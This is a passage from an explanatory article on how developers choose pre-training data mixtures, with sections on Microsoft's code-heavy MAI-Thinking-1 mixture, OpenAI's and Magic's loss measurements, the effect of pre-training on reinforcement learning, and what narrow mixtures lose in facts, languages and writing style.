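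The data mixing law shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are only two sources, technical and general text, and each lowers the loss only on its own kind. If *x* is the share of technical text, let the two losses be *c* + *k*e^(−3*x*) and *c* + *k*e^(−3(1−*x*)). If the technical loss has weight *s* in the target and the general loss has weight 1 − *s*, the best share is:

*x* = 1/2 + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / 6

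When the losses are weighted equally, the best mixture is half technical. With the same data and model, the best technical share rises to 79% if the technical loss has a weight of 85%, and falls to 27% if the weight is 20%.

Microsoft published both the target and the resulting mixture for the base model of MAI-Thinking-1. The target combined losses on nearly 40 held-out sets of text:

target = 0.5 × code + 0.175 × STEM + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual text

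The code tests included private Microsoft projects and records of people programming with AI. For STEM and mathematics, the company used worked solutions to advanced problems. It trained several thousand small models. Its search alternated between adjusting the balance within a category, such as source files against pull requests, and adjusting the balance between categories. It allowed at most eight passes over any dataset, and retested the most promising mixtures with 2.8 times as much compute.

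| Category | Weight in the target | Share of the unique text available | Share of the 30 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50% | 25% | 54.6% |
| STEM | 17.5% | 8% | 15.8% |
| Mathematics | 17.5% | 1% | 5.4% |
| General web pages, PDFs, books and journals | 10% (general knowledge) | 39% | 22.7% |
| Other multilingual text | 5% | 28% | 1.6% |

Sampling in proportion to size would have made the mixture about a quarter code. The search more than doubled that share, while general web pages made up 28% of the available text but 14.9% of the mixture. The mixture has much less web text and much more code than Beam, although Microsoft counts technical web pages under their subjects. Unlike most recent developers, Microsoft used no model-written text in pre-training.

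The shares only partly follow the target weights. Mathematics has the same weight as STEM but a third of its share, mainly because Microsoft had only about 300 billion tokens of mathematical text and already used them more than five times on average. Some sources also help with several categories at once. On a test of graduate-level physics, for example, more PDFs and more mathematical and scientific web pages lowered the loss, while more code did not seem to help, so a company that cared only about physics would have little reason to make half of its mixture code.

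The cleanest comparison would be with a search on the same data that targeted general knowledge, but Microsoft did not publish one. The two mixtures from its earlier generation allow a similar comparison. The developers weighted their tests differently for each, and got one mixture that was about half code and another with much more STEM. They also used different search methods, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

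RegMix's findings also depend on what it measured. It aimed to minimize loss on web pages, and its 13 benchmarks covered common sense, reading and general science, but not programming. Liu and colleagues found that web text was more useful than sources with a better reputation, such as Wikipedia. This result is reasonable for those tests, but it gives little guidance to a company building a coding agent.

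Marin has published the results of its small runs, so other researchers can now test this dependence more directly. They could fit the regression to a different set of benchmarks and see how the recommended weights change, without training more models.

Choosing what to optimize the mixture for remains the hardest part to automate. Microsoft would ideally judge each mixture by the finished model, but post-training every candidate would take too many resources. The company instead uses losses measured during pre-training, and says that finding the ones that best predict later performance is still an open problem.

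## What base models are now measured by

OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020 mostly on ordinary language tasks, such as completing stories, answering factual questions and translating. Developers now focus more on how well a base model predicts program code and mathematical reasoning, and on how much it improves during reinforcement learning. Models trained on more code and STEM text tend to do better on these measures. The measures predict the abilities of coding and reasoning models fairly well, but they are poor predictors of factual knowledge, writing ability and performance in languages other than English.

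### From story endings to program code

Several of Brown and colleagues' tests for GPT-3 were cloze tasks, in which the model supplies the missing end of a passage. Given a few examples, GPT-3 scored 86.4% on one of these, LAMBADA. It also answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA without looking anything up. People who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The tests included some arithmetic, but none required the model to write a working program.

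A mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia suited these tests, but it left GPT-3 unable to program reliably. OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions from descriptions and testers run the code. GPT-3 solved none of the problems, while Codex, a version of it trained on code, solved 28.8%. GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4%. EleutherAI had trained it on the Pile, which included a modest share of code, and on this test that code outweighed GPT-3's much larger size of 175 billion parameters.

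Public tests like HumanEval become less reliable as their questions leak into training data. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI therefore judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss on internal text kept out of training, including the company's own code repository. Outsiders can't train on private code, and loss can show small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

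Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) introduced Paloma, a benchmark that measures a model's loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, rather than on a single private codebase. These include posts from 100 popular Reddit forums. They did not want to assume that a model that predicts one kind of text well will also predict the others well.

### OpenAI's losses on its own code

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most methods in modern AI draw on abilities that come from learning to predict a very large corpus, and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing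 between two equally likely tokens.

The series runs to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model, and every model predicts the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for the research organisation METR:

| Period | Fall in loss per year | Rise in the typical probability of the correct token |
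|---|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2026 | about 0.022 | about 2% |
| Since February 2026 | about 0.156 | about 17% |

The last column follows from the definition of the loss, because a fall of 0.156 multiplies the geometric mean of the probabilities by *e*^0.156, or 1.17. The loss has fallen 7.1 times as fast since February as before.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) expects further gains from pre-training, including some from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the mixture.

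The amount of code in the training data also makes the series harder to interpret. If OpenAI raised the share of code, the loss on its codebase would probably fall even if the model got no better at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord made this objection soon after OpenAI published the figures. Microsoft's mixture experiments support his concern. Among the best mixtures, a lower loss on code always came with a higher loss on web pages.

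Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the objection that loss on code may misrank models. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured their base models' losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous set, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed with the kind of text. This makes serious misranking less likely, but it doesn't rule out a distortion in OpenAI's own series, since OpenAI may have changed its training mixture more than the open developers did.

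Losses in the series may also be hard to compare because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss per token even if a model predicts the text equally well. That change came in 2024, so it can't explain the faster fall since February 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The held-out sample is also small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

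A base model's loss also leaves out everything that happens in post-training. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

predicted score = *a* + *b* × base model's loss + *c* × release date

The constant *c* is the yearly improvement in scores among models with the same base loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Scores at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%), so about half of the progress does not show up in the base model's loss.

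Anthropic published its own loss curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He is more cautious about using it to set limits on AI development.

### Magic's comparison with open models

The AI company Magic wants its models to write code and carry out AI research. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's base models with open-weight ones on private code, research papers and mathematical reasoning. The code came from Magic and from other start-ups whose private codebases it had acquired. The papers were recent and had few citations. For mathematics, Magic had Kimi K3 write step-by-step solutions to private problems and kept those with correct answers.

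The models use different tokenizers, so Magic measured bits per byte:

bits per byte = (average loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Bits per byte also measures how far a model could compress the text, and lower values are better. At 0.202 bits per byte, 1,000 bytes of code would fit into 202 bits, or about 25 bytes.

| Held-out text | Magic's largest model | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
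|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.194 | 0.202 | 0.205 | 0.203 |
| Research papers | 0.383 | 0.404 | 0.421 | 0.406 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.587 | 0.678 | 0.695 | 0.619 |

Even small differences in loss like these take a great deal of compute to achieve. Magic's previous model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code with a loss of 0.202, and ten times as much compute lowered that only to 0.194. Magic estimates that DeepSeek's recipe needs 48 times as much compute as Magic's to reach the same loss on private code, and 127 times as much on mathematical reasoning. Magic's estimated advantage over Nemotron 3 Ultra on mathematical reasoning is smaller, at 15 times.

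These are Magic's claims about its own method, based on tests it designed. As precautions, it removed test documents that shared a 96-character passage with its training data, and it extracted the text of the rest with different software than it used for training. It also asked another company, Fireworks, to check the results for the open models.

The choice of subjects is a bigger problem, because Magic tunes its mixture for code and AI research, while a general model uses part of its compute on text that these three tests don't cover. Magic credits its results to tens of changes in architecture, training methods and data, so the mixture can explain only part of the advantage.

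### How pre-training affects reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts at a problem more likely, so a base model needs to produce a good solution at least occasionally. Its pre-training data affects how often it does.

Base models can differ widely in how well they perform after reinforcement learning. In the 2025 paper *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning to two three-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

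The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, going back after a mistake, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed some of these habits before reinforcement learning, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of the habits, it improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Continuing Llama's pre-training on OpenWebMath text filtered to contain more of the habits also worked, but using a control set with few of them did not. This suggests that the reasoning a text shows can matter as much as its subject.

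The second comparison, *OctoThinker* (2025), tried to close the gap with mid-training. Zengzhi Wang and colleagues trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical data at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion more as the rate fell. In the second stage, they compared short worked solutions, long ones and a mixture. After reinforcement learning, their three-billion-parameter model did about as well as the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Higher-quality mathematical text improved results, and adding questions with answers helped further. Long solutions encouraged deeper reasoning, but could also make the model wordy and the reinforcement learning unstable.

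Neither comparison shows exactly what gave Qwen its advantage, because Alibaba has not published its mixture. Leaked test questions may have raised some of Qwen's mathematics results. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that a Qwen2.5 model could often complete questions from the MATH test after seeing only their first part. Leaked questions are less likely to explain the Countdown result, because developers can generate new number puzzles.

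For code, the most direct evidence comes from Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor makes a code editor, and Composer 2 is its model for agentic programming. The company started from Kimi K2.5, chosen partly because of the model's loss on Cursor's own codebase, and trained it further on mostly code before reinforcement learning.

To find out whether this extra pre-training mattered, Cursor ran a smaller experiment:

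1. It continued the pre-training of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with a small, a medium and a large amount of compute.
2. It fine-tuned each of the three versions on the same small dataset and measured its loss.
3. It gave all three identical reinforcement learning and compared their rewards after the same number of steps.

The versions with lower loss received higher rewards, which supports using loss on code to choose a base model for a coding agent. But the test covered only programming, and three versions of one model are too few to establish a general formula. The Qwen model had also already gone through general pre-training, so the result does not show that a developer could do without web text.

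Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' real sessions, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. That gain combines the effects of continued pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### A model trained only on agent sessions

The most extreme mixture contains no web text. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained small models from scratch only on agent trajectories, mostly from coding agents. The corpus contained about 1.76 million sessions, or roughly 63 billion tokens, and Chai trained each model on it once. Chai then tested the models on 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software repositories. The table compares a standard recipe with one that uses a newer architecture and other improvements. Model sizes exclude the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

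| Approximate size | Standard recipe | Improved recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8 million | 0 of 91 | 3 of 91 |
| 341 million | 15 of 91 | 23 of 91 |
| 905 million | 25 of 91 | 34 of 91 |

These results are remarkable for such small models, given that GPT-3 could not write a short Python function that passed its tests. But the 91 tasks are an easier subset, limited to those that at least three other small models had already solved. For one problem that the smallest model solved, the description included a suggested fix.

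The models also depended indirectly on general pre-training. Chai used no teacher model, but the sessions are records of agents such as Claude Code and OpenHands, which run on broadly trained large language models. The experiment shows that a small model trained on this narrow corpus can imitate how these agents search files, edit code and run tests, without learning from the web pages used to train the larger models.

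Chai's work also shows that loss can be misleading when it is measured on the wrong tokens. In an earlier test, loss on whole agent trajectories ranked models in the wrong order compared with their results on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The cause was the terminal output, which an agent reads but does not write. Loss on only the agent's commands ranked the models in the right direction. Chai therefore chose architectures and training methods by bits per byte on the content of tool calls, using 495 sessions from repositories that were not in the training data.

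### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the base model's existing abilities more reliably. If it adds none, the pre-training mixture limits what the finished model can do, whereas new abilities would let developers make up for more of a base model's weaknesses after pre-training.

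The usual test is to give a model several attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the chance of success in one attempt is *p*, then:

chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it has a 99.4% chance of solving each one. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the first problem 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate has risen from 2% to 45%, but even with 256 attempts per problem it can solve only the first.

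In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem. With many attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more problems. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made the models favour solutions the base models could already produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

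One reply is that the reinforcement learning in such experiments was too short or too narrow. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problems that the base model could not solve no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weak.

Cursor reports a similar result on a much larger scale. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, both the average score and the best-of-*K* score rose. Cursor concludes that the training was "not merely reweighting a fixed pool of reasoning paths". This is evidence against a simple trade-off between reliability and range, at least for programming agents. However, when *K* is fairly small, best-of-*K* scores can rise even if training only reweights solutions the model could already produce, because a rare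 solution that becomes more likely is also more likely to appear in a few attempts.

The two positions may describe different conditions. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), built artificial reasoning problems so that they knew exactly what their models had seen. Reinforcement learning extended the models' range when problems were slightly beyond what pre-training had covered, but not when they were already easy or far too hard. To apply a skill in a new setting, the models needed some examples of that setting in pre-training, though not many.

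This would explain why reinforcement learning can go beyond a base model's abilities and still depend on the data that model was trained on. It also fits Reflection's choice of mid-training problems near the limit of Beam's ability. OpenAI's series and Ivanov's estimate do not settle the dispute, because a finished model's score can rise while the base model's loss stays the same, whether post-training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

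### What narrow mixtures lose

The clearest reason to keep a lot of web text is to teach a model facts. A model can apply one method of reasoning to many problems, but it cannot work out a person's birthplace from other facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted the pre-training documents relevant to each question in a trivia test. The accuracy of the largest BLOOM model rose from about 25% on questions with around ten relevant documents to over 55% on those with around 10,000. The paper also retrained a model without relevant documents for some questions, and the model's accuracy on those questions fell.

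Developers can't easily add such facts later. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), found that a model learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning and, as it learned them, became more likely to give wrong answers about facts it had known before. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach them easily either, because a model that has never seen an obscure fact will rarely guess it and earn a reward.

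Cohere's code-only model and Microsoft's model trained only on synthetic text were both weak on facts, and a loss measured only on code would miss most of this weakness. Magic therefore also tests its models on subjects it gives low priority, such as local news, sports events and facts about well-known people. It fits separate scaling curves for 167 subjects to see where a mixture that improves code makes its models worse.

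An agent with a search tool can look up some of the facts its model can't recall. Composer 2, for example, can search both the web and a user's codebase. Weak recall therefore matters less, especially for details that change often. But search only partly replaces broad training, because the model still needs enough background knowledge to search when it should, choose useful terms and detect wrong answers.

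Models also need enough text in each language. About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English, and this affected its translations. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian into English when given examples in its prompt, compared with 39.9 for the best specialised system at the time. From English into Romanian, it scored only 21.0, compared with 38.5 for the best specialised system. Brown and colleagues thought their tokenizer, which OpenAI had developed for mostly English text, might be partly responsible for the weak score in Romanian.

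A developer can make its model worse at some languages without noticing if the target it optimizes for gives them little weight. Microsoft's mixture for MAI-Thinking-1 has a small multilingual share, which is reasonable for a company that wants a model to program and solve scientific problems in English, but would not be for SK Telecom or Upstage, which need good Korean.

There is much less evidence on writing. Web pages, books and conversations contain styles that are rare in code and textbooks, and the FineWeb-Edu model was worse than the FineWeb model at predicting social media and ordinary web pages. This suggests that training mostly on educational and technical text could narrow a model's range of styles. However, some of Cohere's models trained partly on code gave better answers to open-ended questions than its text-only model. OpenAI had people judge GPT-3's news articles in 2020,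 but neither its new loss series nor Magic's comparison includes a similar test of prose. Post-training also strongly affects style, so it is hard to trace a finished model's writing back to its pre-training data.

Developers sometimes try to reduce a model's ability in a particular area. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement. Because Moonshot did not repeat pre-training for K3.1 Pro, it probably removed the material only from the post-training data, and the base model may have kept much of its knowledge of attacks. Removing such text before pre-training might have a larger effect, but finding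 software weaknesses also requires ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve.
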